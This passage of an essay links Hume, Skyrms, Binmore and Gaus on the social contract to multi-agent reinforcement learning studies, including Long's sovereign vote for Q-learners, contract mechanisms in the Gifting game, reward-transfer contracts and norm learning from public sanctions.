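The reading is less convincing if the meadow can be drained without everyone's help. Skyrms himself notes that when a project needs only a certain number of contributors, a selfish person will help if the group is one short but not if it already has enough. Hume likewise says that in a large group each person looks for an excuse to leave the burden to others, and he concludes that large projects need government. As a group grows, a problem of trust can therefore become something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

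For smaller matters, Hume thought people could do without either a sovereign or an explicit agreement. Two men rowing a boat fall into a rhythm without promising each other anything. The rule that people may keep what they possess also develops from experience, and "acquires force by a slow progression". Skyrms builds on this idea by treating the social contract as a collection of norms, each a convention backed by sanctions, rather than as one grand agreement.

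Gradual learning alone does not explain how such a convention begins, because a population in which almost everyone hunts hare returns to everyone hunting hare. Skyrms explains it through neighbourhoods and through the signals and choice of partners described earlier. Weber's gradually enlarged groups are a laboratory counterpart to Hume's slow progression.

### What each diagnosis requires

If the state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma, the sovereign must fine attackers permanently, because attacking becomes the better choice again as soon as the fine ends. In a stag hunt, enforcement can be temporary, like the altered rewards described earlier. A sovereign who fines hare hunters can abolish the fine once both hunters are past the 2/3 threshold. But escaping an established bad equilibrium requires a larger fine. When everyone hunts hare, a lone stag hunter gets 0, so the fine has to exceed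 2 before anyone wants to switch, which is twice the fine that solves the prisoner's dilemma.

Assurance can in principle work without a fine, because the players only have to change what they expect of each other. A credible announcement might be enough for people who understand the game, but it has no effect on an independent learner, which responds only to what its partner has done. To assure such learners, a designer has to change how their partners act or learn.

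Skyrms, following Ken Binmore, applies the same analysis to reform. The existing social contract takes the place of the state of nature, and the proposed reform takes the place of the stag. People may keep institutions they would all like to replace, because nobody wants to be the only one following the new rules.

### When the better arrangement is also unknown

Players in a stag hunt know the payoff from cooperating, but Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) considers a society that does not know how good its alternatives are. Gaus pictures each possible set of institutions as a point on a landscape, with height representing how just those institutions would be. The landscape is rugged, with many peaks, because changing one institution can make another work much better or much worse.

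A society that accepts only improvements will stop at a local optimum. To move toward a better one, it may have to give up nearby improvements or even become less just for a time. The people deciding whether to do this know a good deal about arrangements similar to their own but very little about distant ones. The title of Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal* refers to the danger of letting a distant ideal override nearby improvements that people can be fairly sure of.

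The resemblance to gradient learning is close. Two hare hunters who both raised their probability of hunting stag would also earn less before they earned more. But they could escape by trusting each other, since both know the payoffs. In Gaus's case, even a ruler whom everyone obeyed could not be sure which changes would lead to a better outcome. His problem is therefore closer to premature convergence than to a failure of coordination, and a sovereign could make matters worse by enforcing a mistaken plan.

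### Stable and efficient, but not necessarily just

An equilibrium can be stable and raise total welfare while treating some people badly. Skyrms gives the example of a version of Chicken in which two individuals contest a resource. If both yield, they get 2 each, and if both fight, they get nothing. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 1. Without a convention, a population settles where two thirds fight and everyone gets 1.33 on average.

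John Maynard Smith and George Price suggested that individuals might evolve to fight when they already hold the resource and yield when they arrive second. If each individual is the owner half the time, this convention raises the average payoff to 2.5. But someone who is always the newcomer gets only 1, less than in the state of nature. The convention is still an equilibrium, because even a permanent newcomer would do worse by fighting an owner, which yields 0.

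Skyrms accepts that evolutionary theory cannot tell people what they ought to do or agree to. He replies that traditional contract theories cannot either, because leading theorists claim to derive the one contract that all reasonable people would accept, yet they derive different ones. In his Tanner Lecture, he adds that existing social contracts are "not altogether admirable" and that people can try to change them.

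Binmore gives fairness a larger role. He argues that a society must first have a stable contract, since an arrangement that is not an equilibrium will not last. But many contracts are stable, and they divide the benefits of cooperation differently. In his view, norms of fairness evolved because they help people settle on one of these contracts without fighting over it. This explains why people have such norms, but a critic can still ask whether a norm that evolved under unequal conditions is fair. Binmore's strongest reply is that anyone who proposes a just arrangement also has to show that people would keep to it.

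### A sovereign for Q-learners

In a Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) tried to build Hobbes's solution into learning agents. Four Q-learners take turns moving around a four-by-four board. Each claims the squares it leaves behind and receives a point per turn for every square it holds. An agent that enters another's territory gains 10 points and the victim loses 25, so each invasion lowers the group's total by 15 points, apart from its effect on territory.

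Ordinary Q-learners kept invading each other, and their scores improved only sporadically. Long then added three mechanisms based on *Leviathan*:

- **Shared updates.** Whenever one agent learns from a move, the others make the same change to their own estimates, as though they had been in its place.
- **A binding vote.** After each round, all four agents vote on whether to defer to a sovereign. If at least three vote to defer, everyone has to stay put and collect income from their territory until the next vote.
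- **Sovereign rewards.** If the vote passes, every agent receives a bonus, which is 10 points in Long's description of the method and 15 in his results. If it fails, those who voted to defer lose 10.

With all three mechanisms, invasions fell to zero and the group's score rose quickly. Long reports the median of three runs of 250,000 steps each.

The fall in invasions is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems, because after a successful vote no agent can move, so no agent can invade. The agents learned to vote for a rule that made invasion impossible. This is close to Hobbes's account, but it does not show that they would leave each other alone if they were free to move.

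Voting to defer is similar to a stag hunt. An agent that votes to defer with too little support loses 10, so a state in which nobody does so is a strict equilibrium. If the other three agents each vote to defer independently with the same probability, and only the sovereign's payments are counted, voting to defer is the better choice when that probability is above 56% with a bonus of 10, or above 48% with a bonus of 15. Counting the damage from invasions would lower these thresholds somewhat. The agents still have to trust each other enough to vote for the sovereign.

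Long's learning rule helps them do so. When a vote passes, even agents that voted against it update their estimates as though they had voted to defer. All four agents therefore learn from a successful vote that deferring is rewarding, while a failed vote penalises at most two. The shared updates also push the four agents in the same direction after every move, so they do not have to change at the same time by chance, as independent learners do. Long calls this mechanism "opponent learning awareness", but it differs from LOLA, whose agents anticipate a partner's next update without copying it.

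Long did not test the three mechanisms separately, so the results do not show which of them mattered. The comparison with ordinary Q-learners does not settle this either. Those agents could also vote and receive the sovereign's payments, but the payments did not enter their learning updates. The sovereign's bonus, which a Hobbesian state would have to collect from someone, is also large. The board has 16 squares, so territory yields at most 4 points per agent per round on average, and the bonus is at least two and a half times that.

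The ordinary Q-learners may have failed because the game has too many states for them to learn, which is unrelated to the state of nature. They keep a separate estimate for every action in every state, and Long puts the number of states at about 67 million. Even that seems much too low, because each of the 12 squares without an agent on it can be unclaimed or belong to any of four agents, which allows 244 million patterns of territory for a single placement of the agents. In 250,000 steps, an agent would see almost none of these states, so it would keep reaching ones it had learned nothing about. The vote may have helped as much by making the game simpler as by making it peaceful, since a successful vote leaves the board unchanged, and agents that keep voting to defer therefore face the same few states repeatedly and can learn them quickly.

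Long also played trained agents against each other in pairs to find out which game they were in. His cooperative agents were those trained with the three mechanisms, and his defecting agents were the ordinary Q-learners. One run gave these payoffs to the agent named in each row, averaged over 100,000 steps:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative agent** | 0.459 | 0.426 |
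| **Defecting agent** | 0.446 | 0.455 |

This is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates with probability above 69%. But the reward for mutual cooperation is less than 1% higher than for mutual defection, so the state of nature in this table is almost as good as civil society. The result also varies by chance, since only about two thirds of 15 runs with the same rewards produced a stag hunt. Long suggests that raising the bonus for invading relative to the penalty would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is plausible, but these runs cannot establish it because they did not vary the rewards.

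The vote also raises the problem of justice again, because it fixes each agent's territory as it stands. An agent that seized several squares before the vote continues to collect income from them as long as votes keep passing, and the group's total score would not reflect this.

### Contracts between learning agents

A contract lets agents make binding agreements without handing their decisions to a sovereign. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, tested contracts in a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour, and on every turn it must give one of them to another player or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it.

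If everyone discards, the game ends in a three-way draw worth 1/3 each. Two players who swapped chips would beat the third and get 1/2 each. But giving is risky, because a player can do even better by accepting a gift and giving nothing back. Independent learners soon stopped giving. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another's gifts, the copied learner discovered that giving increased its reward. Three independent learners could not establish reciprocity themselves, though one could learn to benefit from it once it existed.

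Hughes and colleagues then let each player propose a contract on every turn, naming a partner and an action for each of them. If two players proposed matching contracts, the environment made them carry out those actions. When two of the three players could use contracts, they consistently shared the prize. When all three could, they competed to be in the winning pair, and fewer chips went to waste.

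Binding contracts are effective because an agent loses nothing by making an offer that nobody matches. Suppose the hunters in the running stag hunt example could sign a contract to hunt stag, and always hunted hare without one. Each hunter gets 3 if they both sign and 2 otherwise. If they offer the contract with probabilities x and y, each expects 2 + xy. The slope of the first hunter's expected payoff with respect to x is y, which is never negative, so there is no bad basin of attraction. Two gradient learners that each start with a 1% chance of offering, and use a step size of 0.1, reach 50% after about 41 updates. Long's penalty for unsupported votes brings back the risk of acting without support, which a contract can remove.

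Contracts are harder to learn when agents can break them. In another version, agents had six time steps to fulfil a contract and received a penalty of 1 if they failed. They could avoid the penalty by keeping their contracts or by never signing any. Early in training, agents acted almost at random and often broke their contracts, so they learned not to sign them before they learned how to keep them.

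To prevent this, the researchers regularly picked a contract at random for two players and made each propose it with a probability of at least one half. The two proposals then matched at least a quarter of the time, which gave the agents joint experience that separate exploration rarely provides. The agents first agreed to discard, and later found that agreeing to exchange gifts was better. They still gave less than agents with binding contracts, probably because some players broke their promises.

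When two players cooperated better, the third player's expected prize fell from 1/3 to zero. As with pricing programs, whether a change counts as escaping a bad equilibrium depends on whose rewards are included.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts that transfer reward between agents instead of dictating their actions. One agent proposes the terms, and the others can accept or refuse. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a contract could require an agent that defects on a cooperator to give the cooperator 1.5. The defector would then get 2.5 instead of 4, and the cooperator 2.5 instead of 1. Cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does, and if both cooperate, no transfer is needed. Unlike Long's sovereign, this contract needs no outside source of reward, although something still has to enforce the transfer.

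They prove that if agents can observe the whole state of the game and have a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises total reward. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' strategies remain in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards.) The theorem does not guarantee that learning agents will reach such an equilibrium or that they will share the gain fairly, since an agent that proposes the terms may be able to keep most of it.

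### Learning from public sanctions

Agents may also learn norms by seeing which behaviour others punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) trained agents that learned separately but could all observe every act of punishment. Each agent learned to predict whether the group would approve of an action, and received an internal reward for punishing in line with the group. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they helped the agents reach better outcomes.

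This is closer to Hume's account than to Hobbes's, since no central authority decides what to punish. But punishment can support a bad norm as easily as a good one. If a group in the running stag hunt example took 2 points from anyone who hunted stag, two stag hunters would get only 1 each, and all-hare would become the only equilibrium. The agents would then be stuck there even if they trusted each other completely.

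The designers also gave the agents a motive to punish. Punishing someone usually takes effort or invites retaliation, so a self-interested agent would prefer to leave it to others. A group may therefore fail to maintain sanctions for the same reason that it fails to drain the meadow. Hughes and colleagues likewise built enforcement into the environment, and they say it is an open problem how a system of contracts could arise and last among learning agents without built-in enforcement.
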